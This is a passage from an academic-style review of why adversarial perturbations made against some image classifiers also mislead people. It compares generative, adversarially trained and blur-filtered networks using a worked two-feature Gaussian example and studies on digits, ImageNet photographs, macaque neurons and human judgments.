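| ABS | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 | 80% | 8% |
| ABS with pixels rounded to black or white | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 | 39% | 77% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 | 53% | 22% |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 | 35% | 88% |
| Plain network | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 | 8% | 0% |
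| Plain network with rounded pixels | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 | 3% | 64% |

An L2 change must be about twice as large to mislead ABS as to mislead the plain network. But the adversarially trained network in this comparison was trained against L-infinity changes, and Schott and colleagues didn't include one trained against L2 changes. The L2 results therefore don't compare ABS with its strongest discriminative competitor.

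The order reverses on the L-infinity measure, where ABS gets only 8% of digits right when every pixel may change by up to 0.3. Much of this weakness comes from ABS's score, which compares images by squared distance. This protects ABS against small L2 changes, but changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.23 produces an L2 distance of 0.23 × √784, or about 6.4, which is nearly three times the L2 change that is typically enough to mislead ABS. Rounding the pixels helps because the original digits are almost purely black and white, so rounding removes most small changes. It also helps the plain network, which then matches the adversarially trained network's median of 0.34 without any generative modelling.

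Schott and colleagues also looked at the smallest L2 perturbations that fooled each model. Those against the plain network were almost invisible. Those against the adversarially trained network were visible but made little sense as digits, while many of those against ABS moved the digit toward another one. These are the researchers' own impressions, and the perturbations against ABS were also larger, typically 2.3 compared with 1.4 for the adversarially trained network, which gave them more room to turn a 4 into a 9.

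The attack method also affects how the adversarial images look. One attack, designed for ABS, repeatedly mixes into the image a little of a wrong digit generated by ABS, so its results will look like a blend of two digits. This attack can't account for all the meaningful images, since other attacks on ABS needed slightly smaller changes. But attacks on a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a digit by finding the most similar training image, also produced some blends, so comparing whole images by distance may be enough to produce them.

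ABS's response to noise is harder to explain by distance alone. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and altered it to raise a model's confidence in a chosen digit to 90%. They succeeded with the plain and the adversarially trained networks, and the resulting images were unrecognizable. ABS was never that confident about images that didn't look like digits. This is partly because of the constant η in its formula for the label probabilities, but adding the same constant to ordinary networks didn't help. The constant works only if a model's scores drop when an image doesn't look like any digit, and an ordinary network's scores don't necessarily drop.

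Li, Bradshaw and Sharma compared generative and discriminative classifiers more closely by building four generative and three discriminative ones from similar parts and changing how the image, the label and a hidden code depend on one another. Under their L2 attack on the generative classifiers, many 4s drifted toward 9s, and many 1s toward 7s or very thin 3s and 8s. L-infinity attacks were more damaging. One with a limit of 0.3 left all four generative digit classifiers, much like ABS, with less than 10% accuracy.

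They also tested whether an attacker can make the classifier mislabel an image while avoiding their detector of improbable images. When the attacker ignored the detector, one generative classifier labelled only 35.5% of the altered digits correctly, but the detector caught 91% of the successful attacks. When the attacker put most of the effort into avoiding the detector, the detector caught only 11.5% of the successful attacks, but the classifier labelled 90.5% of the digits correctly. On digits, at least, fooling the classifier conflicts with avoiding the detector, as we would expect if an image has to look like a 9 to pass as a normal 9.

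Li and colleagues also measured transfer, on which all the human experiments depend. Digits altered to mislead one generative classifier cut the accuracy of the other three to between 18% and 29%, while the discriminative classifiers still labelled 50% to 54% of the same images correctly. So the two families tend to make different mistakes. If people used a generative method, one might expect these images to mislead them more than images made to mislead discriminative classifiers. Li and colleagues didn't test this, because their study, like Schott and colleagues', had no human subjects.

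### A worked example with two features

Generative classifiers model how images arise and make human-like mistakes, but this doesn't show that the modeling causes the mistakes. A small invented example illustrates why.

Suppose an image has only two features. The feature s is easy to see, like the gap at the top of a 4. It averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The feature t is too faint to see. It averages +0.05 in class A and −0.05 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both. Both features follow Gaussian distributions and vary independently within each class, and the two classes are equally common. The feature t is more reliable than s because the class averages are ten standard deviations apart in t and only four in s.

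In a generative classifier, a Gaussian feature with averages of +m and −m and a standard deviation of σ adds 2m/σ² times its value to the logarithm of the odds for class A. With the true standard deviations, the weights are 2 × 1/0.25 = 8 for s and 2 × 0.05/0.0001 = 1000 for t, so

log-odds = 8s + 1000t

A typical A image has s = 1 and t = 0.05, which gives log-odds of 58. To flip the label, an attacker has to bring the log-odds down to zero. The smallest L2 change that does so is 58 / √(8² + 1000²), or about 0.058, which a person would not notice. Nearly all of the change is in t, which drops from 0.05 to about −0.008, while s goes from 1 to 0.9995.

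Now suppose that the person who builds the classifier assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 for both features. The averages and Bayes' rule stay the same, but the weight on t falls to 2 × 0.05/0.25 = 0.4:

log-odds = 8s + 0.4t

The same A image now has log-odds of 8.02, and the smallest change that flips its label is about 1.0. Nearly all of that change is in s, which falls from 1 to 0, so the visible feature disappears and the image lies halfway between the two classes.

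| | Exact spreads | Equal spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 8s + 1000t | 8s + 0.4t |
| Smallest L2 change that flips a typical image | 0.058 | 1.0 |
| What changes | almost only t | almost only s |
| Errors on ordinary images | about 4 in 100 million | about 2.2% |

Both classifiers are generative, and invisible changes can mislead only the one with the better model of the images. The classifier with the wrong spread for t makes more mistakes on ordinary images, but its adversarial examples would make sense to a person.

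The direction of the change explains why. The average B image differs from the average A image by −2 in s and −0.1 in t. The weights 8 and 0.4 have the same ratio, so the best attack on the equal-spread classifier moves an image straight toward the average member of the other class, like a 4 that drifts toward a 9. With the exact spreads, the best attack runs almost at a right angle to that line.

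ABS is more like the equal-spread classifier, since its score uses the same σ for every pixel. It is much more flexible, though, because it compares an image with every 9 it can generate instead of one average 9. Still, a score based on squared distance would favour meaningful adversarial examples even in a far simpler model. The KDE, which did so well on controversial digits, also uses the same spread for every pixel.

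### Perfect models would agree

In this example, a discriminative classifier that learned p(y|x) exactly would also compute 8s + 1000t, because the correct label probabilities are the same whether a classifier learns them directly or derives them from p(x|y) using Bayes' rule. An attacker who saw only the labels could not tell the two classifiers apart. So if a generative classifier has more human-like adversarial examples, the reason must be the likelihood its builders chose or the way its learning is imperfect.

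This argument applies only where the data determine the answer. Suppose the images have a third feature, u, which is zero in every real image. A linear classifier can then put any weight on u without changing its answers on real images, but an attacker can exploit a large weight by changing u. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) studies a similar case and proves that gradient descent from a random start can end at a classifier that is optimal on real data but easy to attack. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the general point that an optimal classifier can have adversarial examples only if the data leave part of the input space empty.

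The second half of that statement is consistent with the two-feature example, where the data fill the whole space and a tiny change still flips the label, because the two define errors differently. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* compares the classifier with the true labelling rule, which in the example favours class B once t has changed. A person who can't see t would still answer A, so an answer can be statistically correct without being human-like.

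Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built realistic image datasets for which they could compute the optimal classifier. Even when that classifier was robust, convolutional networks trained on the data learned vulnerable ones, so the vulnerability in those cases came from imperfect learning and was not forced by the data. But support vector machines with a radial kernel consistently learned robust classifiers from the same data. These machines are discriminative and classify an image by its distance from stored examples, so the result again suggests that comparing images by distance can provide much of the robustness without a generative model.

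*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) separates the two causes geometrically. It describes a range of optimal linear classifiers, from the one with the weakest adversarial examples to the one with the fewest errors. The two classifiers in the example sit at opposite ends of that range. Moving toward the accurate end reduces errors but makes the classifier more vulnerable. A classifier can also go past the accurate end, becoming more vulnerable without making fewer errors, if it relies too heavily on features that vary little. This happens when training does too little to prevent overfitting.

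Adversarial training can restore some of a classifier's robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses a Gaussian model in which training against L2 perturbations changes the spread the model learns. The most effective attack can then point more directly from one class average toward the other. In the example, the builder got much the same effect by assuming a larger spread for t, and neither change depends on the classifier being generative.

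### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the generative view can accept all of this and answer that the choice of likelihood is part of their theory, which doesn't require the brain to model every pixel exactly. Human eyes are imprecise, and a good generative model of what reaches the brain would include that imprecision. Suppose an observer's senses add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both s and t. The best possible rule for this observer is close to 4s + 0.4t, and flipping its answer on a typical image takes a change of about 1.0. The larger spread then correctly describes what the observer can see.

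This is a good explanation of why people ignore t. But a discriminative classifier trained on equally noisy measurements would learn the same rule, so the cause would be the noise rather than generative classification.

Another reply is that real classifiers learn from limited data. A discriminative classifier can stop learning once a few features separate its training images, whereas a generative one has to model everything in them. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found that this difference can greatly affect accuracy. One of their tests uses bird pictures whose backgrounds usually, but not always, match the kind of bird. On the group of images where each classifier was least accurate, a diffusion-based generative classifier reached 79.4% accuracy and a standard discriminative network 32.2%.

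The researchers studied the effect in a simple Gaussian problem. One feature always identified the class, a shortcut feature matched the class 90% of the time, and more than a thousand other features were noise. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative method, put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples. Logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, relied on the shortcut until it had been trained on thousands. The generative method's advantage depended on the reliable feature varying little within each class. When they raised that feature's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression.

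These results support the claim that generative training leads to different features. They are weaker evidence about adversarial images, which the study did not test. Linear discriminant analysis divides the difference between the class averages by the variance, as in the two-feature example. It therefore favours features that vary little, and t varies least. This preference keeps a classifier from relying on an unreliable background, and it would also make the classifier depend on a faint but reliable signal that people can't see.

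Li, Kumar and Pathak also trained the same kind of text model with three objectives and measured its accuracy on the hardest group of online comments. Learning p(y|x) gave 35.7%, learning p(x) and p(y|x) together gave 35.4%, and learning p(x|y) gave 61.4%. JEM, a hybrid model, also combines p(x) and p(y|x), although it ties them together more closely. The text result is a reason not to assume that adding p(x) to the training always brings the benefits of a generative classifier.

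## The view that robustness, not generative modelling, makes perturbations work on people

In the two-feature example, a classifier's adversarial examples made sense to people when it put little weight on the faint feature t, whether or not it was generative. The robustness view extends this point to classifiers in general. If no small change can alter a classifier's answer, an attacker has to make a large one, and the large changes that work will mostly affect the features that make an image a 4, for example. People rely on the same features, so they see the change too, whatever the classifier's training goal was. On this view, ABS is one robust classifier among several.

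A classifier could resist every small perturbation and still be fooled by large ones that mean nothing to a person. Schott and colleagues thought they saw this in an adversarially trained digit network, where the perturbations that fooled it were visible but made little sense as digits. Supporting this view therefore requires a reason why robustness should favour the features people use, and evidence from people that it does.

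### Features that survive an attack

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* supplies the vocabulary. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled so that its average is 0 and its variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label:

E[y f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

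E[min over permitted δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. In the two-feature example, s scores 0.89 on the first test and t scores 0.98, so t is more useful. If an attacker can shift a feature by 0.1, the score of s falls to 0.80, but the score of t falls to −0.98, so t now indicates the wrong class almost as reliably as it did the right one before.

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that real photographs contain many features like t. In one, the researchers altered photographs slightly until an ordinary network gave them a wrong label, then stored them under that label. To a person, the training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. Yet a new network trained on it classified ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that distinguish cats from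 dogs, even though people can't see them.

In the other experiment, the researchers built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. They took unrelated pictures and changed them until that network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original training images. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with considerable robustness. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. So the features in the training data can determine whether a classifier is robust, even when the training method stays the same. The researchers allow that some adversarial examples have other causes.

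Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task that forces a choice between the two kinds of feature. One strong feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The other features, say 10,000 of them, are weak: each leans toward the correct label by only 0.04, against random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features gives the right label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.08 can make every weak feature lean toward the wrong label while hardly changing the strong one. The researchers prove that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under this attack. A classifier trained adversarially relies on the strong feature and scores 95% with or without the attack.

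Even a perfect generative classifier would be easy to mislead here, as in the two-feature example. Tsipras and colleagues expect robust networks to be closer to human vision, since people ignore tiny pixel changes and adversarial training teaches networks to do the same. But a network can ignore the same changes as a person and still respond to different ones.

### Why the gradients look meaningful

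An attacker follows the gradient, which measures how changing each pixel affects the network's output. Drawn as a picture, the gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradient of an adversarially trained network shows visible parts of the object. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. A perturbation that follows them will change an animal's ears or eyes rather than scatter specks across the picture.

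Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Only a tiny fraction of possible pixel arrangements look like photographs, and the researchers picture them as a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. A small step along the surface leads to another plausible photograph, perhaps with a slightly longer ear, while a step off it adds something that photographs don't contain.

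Split the gradient g into a part along the surface, g_on, and a part that points away from it, g_off. If every pixel receives a little random noise of variance σ², the output changes by about g · noise, and the average squared change is σ²‖g‖². Noise that only leads off the surface produces an average squared change of σ²‖g_off‖². Therefore

(sensitivity to off-surface noise) / (sensitivity to all noise) = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

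A network that mostly ignores off-surface noise must have a gradient that lies mostly along the surface, and the reverse is also true. This equivalence is exact only in the limit of very small noise.

Robust training should reduce g_off more than g_on, even though it penalizes sensitivity equally in every direction. One method adds a penalty λ‖g‖², which equals λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖². The training images all lie on the surface, and the network has to respond to differences along it to tell cats from dogs, so reducing g_on lowers accuracy while reducing g_off does not. Srinivas and colleagues call this argument informal and say they have no rigorous proof.

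Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell while sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same. Past a certain point, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped with it. The researchers also compared the networks' gradients with the score of a diffusion model, which is the direction of change that makes an image more probable under that model. The resemblance grew with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. Evidently a network can be too robust to have meaningful gradients, which the simple version of the robustness view doesn't predict.

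The researchers measured the resemblance with an automatic similarity score and did not ask people, as was common in this literature. A 2020 review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, observed that claims about human-like robust networks rested mostly on visualizations and that no one had yet studied such networks thoroughly.

### Perturbations of equal size, shown to people

Gaziv and colleagues provided much of that evidence in 2023, in work later retitled *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. They used four ResNet50 networks that differed only in adversarial training. One had none, and the other three were trained against L2 perturbations of up to 1, 3 or 10. They used each network to perturb the same photographs, with size limits between 0.1 and 50, and collected judgments from 119 people online. They corrected the results for each person's rate of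 careless answers.

They focused on perturbations of up to 30 because random noise of that size leaves people's recognition intact. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. At size 30, perturbations from the network trained at 3 led people to give up the original category on about 90% of trials. Perturbations from the ordinary network had very little effect at any size up to 30.

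The targeted perturbations, which aimed at one wrong category, allow a finer comparison. The researchers estimated how large a perturbation had to be before people chose the target category more than 10% of the time. The required size was 9 with the network trained at 3, 11 with the network trained at 10, and 196 with the network trained at 1. Blending in a real photograph from the target category required 47. Perturbations from the ordinary network never passed the 10% threshold. So a little adversarial training was worse than simple blending, and the strongest training was slightly worse than the intermediate level, much as the work on gradients would suggest.

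These results show that a classifier doesn't need generative training for its perturbations to change what people report. They also show that a perturbation's size alone is not enough, since perturbations of equal size had opposite outcomes. They don't show that every robust network would work, because perturbations from networks trained against L-infinity changes moved people toward the target significantly less than those from L2-trained networks. The digit network whose perturbations made little sense to Schott and colleagues was also trained against L-infinity changes.

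People also differed from the robust networks. When Gaziv and colleagues tested a second network, trained in the same way from a different random start, people needed perturbations about twice as large as the network did to make errors as often. When the starting image was pure noise, people chose the target category 70% of the time, even though the images for some categories often looked unconvincing. People had to choose one of nine categories and could not answer "none of these", so they may have chosen "frog" for an image that only faintly resembled one.

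Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, reversed the procedure and made pictures easier to recognize by changing them to raise a robust network's logit for the correct category. When 62 people saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, their accuracy was 75% on the originals and 84% on pictures altered by an L2 distance of up to 20. Three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting did not help significantly, though they changed the pictures more, by average L2 distances of 26, 43 and 106. This is further evidence that the size of a change alone doesn't explain its effect on people, although these tools don't aim at any category.

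The researchers then used the altered pictures to teach novices to tell apart four species of moth, which were given made-up names. They reduced the enhancement as training went on. On a test with new, unaltered pictures, novices who had trained on ordinary pictures got 47% right and those who had trained on enhanced pictures got 58%, against 25% for guessing. For photographs of skin lesions, the figures were 38% and 45%. When the researchers also began training with pictures that the network rated as easy, the results rose to 60% for moths and 47% for skin lesions.

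This is a harder test than getting people to answer "frog". The learners had no concept of these moths that a perturbation could trigger, so the enhancement must have directed them to features that also help with unaltered pictures. But the network can represent a category narrowly. Strong enhancement made pictures of benign moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs, whereas real benign moles vary a good deal.

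### Neurons and sounds

If robust networks respond to the same features as people, their perturbations should also affect the brain. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) designed adversarial attacks on neurons in monkeys' visual systems. The neurons were about as sensitive to small perturbations as units in adversarially trained networks, contrary to the common belief that brains are much harder to disturb.

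Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to control chosen neurons by changing only the picture an animal saw. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of object vision, and used the recordings to link a network model to about ten sites in each animal. Overnight, the model designed perturbations meant to excite one site without affecting the others. One site that fired between 54 and 294 times a second in response to ordinary pictures averaged 514 in response to the perturbed ones, which looked almost unchanged. The intended effects were much larger than the side effects, but smaller than the model had predicted.

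That study focused on a single model, so it can't show whether adversarial training mattered. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one. Both predicted the responses of macaque neurons to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in eleven steps, from a predicted decrease in firing to a predicted increase. The actual firing followed the robust network's predictions with an average correlation of 0.86 in one monkey and 0.71 in the other, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 for the ordinary network. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) reports a larger comparison with five macaques and ten networks, in which both a convolutional network and a vision transformer controlled neurons consistently after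 adversarial training.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how two models can predict a neuron's responses equally well but differ greatly in how well they control it. Suppose a model predicts the response as w · x, where x lists the features of an image and w their weights. Some features, such as very fine detail, hardly vary among natural images, so large errors in their weights barely affect prediction. For the same reason, the feature u in the previous section, which was zero in every real image, could take any weight. But to drive the neuron, the experimenter changes the image in the direction of w, so every wrong weight makes the change less effective.

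Wang and colleagues report that some networks that couldn't drive neurons with their own images could still predict which images from other networks would do so. This suggests that ordinary networks already contain many of the features that neurons respond to, and that adversarial training helps mainly by removing sensitivity to other things. Removing that sensitivity would not require generative modelling of images.

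The pattern also appears in hearing. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere used an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of a word-recognition network to predict activity in the human auditory cortex (*Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, 2025). The two versions were nearly indistinguishable on natural sounds. The researchers then synthesized sounds for which the two sets of predictions were uncorrelated and played them to six new people in a scanner. The adversarially trained version stayed accurate, but the ordinary version's accuracy fell almost to zero. They later reported an advantage for the adversarially trained version in every region they tested (*Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, 2026).

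As with controversial images, the search will most easily shift the prediction of the more sensitive network. The ordinary network's failure is real, but these sounds are especially likely to expose it.

Robust networks don't resemble the brain more on every measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* measured how closely two systems' evidence for one class over another varies together from image to image. Nine adversarially trained networks had an average correlation of 0.27 with macaque visual cortex, slightly lower than other networks. Networks with similar adversarial training reached 0.69 with one another. Adversarial training may therefore improve a network's response to small changes around an image without making its overall organization more brain-like. The effects on people don't require more than this improved response because,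 as Reznik and colleagues point out, perturbations can transfer between systems that correspond only in part.

### How much of the effect is size

A perturbation can affect people because it is large or because it changes the features they use to recognise the image. Comparisons that use only the smallest successful attack on each model, such as those by Schott and colleagues on digits, do not separate these two explanations.

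The two-feature example lets us separate the effects of an attack's size and direction exactly. Suppose that a person sees only s. The smallest successful attack on the exact-spread classifier changes s by about 0.0005, and the smallest one on the equal-spread classifier changes it by 1.0, about 2,150 times as much. Size accounts for a factor of 17, because the second attack has a size of 1.0 and the first has a size of 0.058. Direction accounts for the remaining factor of about 125, because nearly all of the second attack goes into s and less than 1% of the first one does. If an experimenter enlarged the first attack to a size of 1.0, it would change s by only 0.008, and any difference that people still noticed between the two attacks would be due to direction.

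For real classifiers, the division depends on the experiment:

| Comparison | Size of the changes | Whose responses |
|---|---|---|
| ABS and other digit classifiers (Schott and colleagues) | smallest that succeeded, larger for ABS | the researchers' own impressions |
| Generative and discriminative classifiers built from similar parts (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma) | smallest found for each model | the researchers' own impressions |
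| Controversial images (Golan and colleagues) | no limit | 30 people per experiment |
| Adversarially trained and ordinary ResNet50s (Gaziv and colleagues) | same limits | 119 people |
| Robust enhancement and photo-editing tools (Talbot and colleagues) | larger for the editing tools | 62 people |
| Robust and ordinary control of neurons (Prince and colleagues) | equal steps in predicted firing | neurons in two macaques |

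Only the ResNet50 comparison measures how people are affected by perturbations of the same size made against different classifiers. None of those classifiers is generative.

The monkey experiments don't match the size of the picture changes either, because they use equal steps in predicted firing, not in pixels. A picture may need a larger change before a less sensitive network predicts the same rise in firing, and the effect of a larger change is easier to detect in noisy recordings. Misplaced weights are a plausible explanation for the robust network's advantage, but larger changes could account for part of it.

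To compare ABS with a discriminative classifier using perturbations of the same size, experimenters would have to choose a size large enough to mislead ABS, because a perturbation too small to do that may not change what people see either. They would then continue the attack on the discriminative classifier up to that size, long after that classifier had changed its answer. Gaziv and colleagues did this with their ordinary network.

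### Whether robust classifiers are partly generative

Defenders of the generative view can answer that adversarial training turns a classifier into something close to a generative model. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) describes earlier work that used a single robust classifier to generate pictures, fill in missing parts, turn sketches into images and make a dog look like a cat. Using an ordinary classifier to alter the dog only makes it look grainy. Tsipras and colleagues found smooth transitions between classes that reminded them of generative models, and the resemblance between a robust classifier's gradients and a diffusion model's score also supports this answer. If a robust network has learned how images of each class look, the fact that its perturbations work on people would support the generative view.

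Bayes' rule limits how far this can go. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x)

The left side is what a classifier can learn from labels. The first term on the right is the score for a class, and the second describes how to make an image more probable whatever its class. Multiplying every class's density by the same function of x changes both terms on the right by the same amount, so the left side stays the same. Labels therefore determine only how the classes compare, not how probable an image is. A robust network may have learned how to make a picture more like a cat without learning whether the picture is a plausible image.

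The experiments with noise support this. Schott and colleagues could make an adversarially trained digit network confident about unrecognizable patterns, but couldn't do the same with ABS. Reznik and colleagues note that when Golan and colleagues made images that two robust networks classified differently, people often couldn't recognize anything in them. A network that had learned p(x|y) well, and used its value rather than only comparing it across classes, should have rejected such images.

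Robustness and meaningful gradients also don't always occur together. Sandoval-Segura cites work in which training against a weak attack gave a network perceptually aligned gradients but little or no robustness, and Srinivas and colleagues found that too much robustness spoils the gradients. Neither result fits the idea that people respond to a perturbation just because the classifier was hard to mislead. The direction of the gradient is a better candidate explanation. On this view, a perturbation works on people when the classifier responds mainly to differences that occur among real images of different classes. Adversarial training, generative modelling, or a well-chosen assumption about noise, as in the two-feature example, could each produce such a classifier.

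The two views still imply different results for equally robust classifiers. Perturbations made against the generative classifier should affect people more than perturbations of the same size made against the other if generative inference matters in its own right, but not if robustness is the whole explanation. The near-tie on controversial photographs favours robustness. ABS's lead on controversial digits favours generative inference, but without a comparison of ABS's robustness with that of an L2-trained network, greater robustness could also explain that lead.

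## The view that blurred input or other design differences explain the likeness

According to the generative and robustness views, some classifiers behave like people because of what they learn. A third view attributes the likeness to more ordinary design differences, above all how much of a picture's fine detail reaches the classifier. This view arose from a dispute over text-to-image models, whose mistakes on distorted photographs are unusually similar to people's. Neither side tested adversarial perturbations, so the results are only indirect evidence about them.

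### Shape bias and error consistency

Jaini and colleagues used three text-to-image models as classifiers. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are both diffusion models, but Imagen works directly on pixels, while Stable Diffusion first compresses the picture into a code. Parti turns a picture into a sequence of symbols and computes the exact probability of that sequence given a caption. Each model chose among captions of the form "A bad photo of a dog", and none was trained as a classifier.

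The human answers came from a public benchmark called model-vs-human. Ninety people viewed pictures for 200 milliseconds each, with a patch of noise after each one, and assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Twelve of the benchmark's 17 picture sets contain pictures altered by distortions such as noise, low contrast or rotation, and the other five include sketches and silhouettes. The distortions are the same for every model, so unlike adversarial perturbations, they don't target a particular model's weaknesses.

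One set measures shape bias. Its 1,200 pictures combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a dog covered in clock faces. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias averages 96%. The score can be misleading because it counts only answers that name the shape or the texture. For example, a hypothetical model that named the shape in 540 of 1,200 pictures, the texture in 60 and something unrelated in the other 600 would have a shape bias of 90%, although it recognized the shape in fewer than half of the pictures.

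Error consistency covers all 17 sets and measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures. Two observers who are usually right will often agree by chance, so the measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each label 72 of 100 pictures correctly. They are both right on 60 and both wrong on 16, so they agree on 76%. Chance agreement is 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%, which gives a kappa of about 0.40. Pairs of people in the benchmark average 0.43. Kappa ignores which wrong label each observer gives. If a person takes a cat for a dog and a model labels the same cat a truck, they count as agreeing. This is a serious gap for adversarial images, because the claim is that people and models switch to the same wrong class.

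| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| Imagen (64 × 64 pixels) | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion (512 × 512) | 93% | 0.26 | 69% |
| Parti (256 × 256) | 92% | 0.23 | 58% |
| CLIP, one caption per class | 80% | 0.26 | 55% |
| CLIP, 80 captions per class | 57% | 0.28 | 71% |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.26 | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.21 | 56% |
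| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.18 | 43% |

CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and ViT-22B is a very large discriminative network that held the previous record for shape bias. All three text-to-image models beat that record, but only Imagen stands out on error consistency. Stable Diffusion ties with ViT-22B, and Parti does worse than CLIP. A minor design choice can also matter a lot. In the two CLIP rows, the same network has a shape bias of 80% with one caption per class and 57% with 80 captions per class. The text-to-image models used one caption per class, so the 80% figure is the fairer comparison.

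Jaini and colleagues also tested the models on visual illusions. They gave the models a drawing that people can see as either a rabbit or a duck and asked for a reconstruction under each caption. The models drew a rabbit facing right or a duck facing left, in the places where people see them. This evidence is much weaker. It covers four pictures, and the researchers judged the reconstructions themselves. One of the models that passed, Muse, labelled even undistorted photographs at about chance level when they tried to use it as a classifier, so a model can redraw an illusion convincingly without being able to recognize objects.

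The way the benchmark collected its human answers also limits what the results can show about generative inference. People saw each picture briefly, followed by noise meant to interrupt feedback in the brain. If human vision makes a quick discriminative guess and then checks it generatively, as Kriegeskorte proposes, these answers come mostly from the guess. A generative classifier may therefore match them for some reason other than that people also use generative inference.

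### Blurring the picture for a discriminative model

The Imagen classifier works on images of only 64 by 64 pixels. Imagen normally generates an image at that size and then enlarges it with two further models, but the classifier doesn't use those two. Every test picture must therefore first be shrunk to that size, which removes most of its fine detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that this shrinking makes Imagen's classifications look human.

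They tested the idea on OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP that has no model of how pictures arise. They changed only the pictures the network received. In one condition, they shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again. In another, they applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

| Pictures given to OpenCLIP | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
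|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| Shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Gaussian blur, width 2.5 pixels | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |
| Filter fitted to the human answers | 95% | 0.38 | 73% |

With the blur, OpenCLIP matches people's average shape bias and closes half the gap in error consistency between Imagen and people. Nearly all the networks Wolff and colleagues tried, not just OpenCLIP, moved closer to people. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% without new training.

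As blur gets stronger, shape bias keeps rising, because texture is mostly fine detail and disappears before shape does. Error consistency, however, rises to a peak and then falls.

To find the best possible filter, the researchers used an optimization procedure to set the strength of each spatial frequency (level of fineness in the picture) so that the model's errors matched people's. The resulting filter kept mainly the coarse frequencies, which supports the choice of blur. But the 0.38 score is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers fitted 12,544 numbers to fewer than 12,000 pictures without testing the result on separate pictures, although they did constrain the filter to be smooth.

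The closer match in accuracy may also explain some of the gain, especially on individual distortions where the gap to people was larger, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. OpenCLIP is more accurate than people on the original pictures and exactly as accurate after the blur, and a mismatch in accuracy lowers the highest possible kappa. If a model is right 95% of the time and a person is right 72% of the time, kappa is only 0.24 even when the person also fails on every picture the model gets wrong. But at OpenCLIP's original accuracy of 78%, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.84. Human-level accuracy also doesn't guarantee human-like errors. CLIP with 80 captions is 71% accurate and scores 0.28, and a transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet is 73% accurate and scores 0.21.

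Wolff and colleagues think the conflict between accuracy and likeness to people has a more basic cause than the formula, because a machine that outperforms people must use features that people don't. In the two-feature example, for instance, the classifier that relied on the faint feature t made almost no mistakes, but it was also the one that an invisible change could mislead.

### Why blur may match what people see

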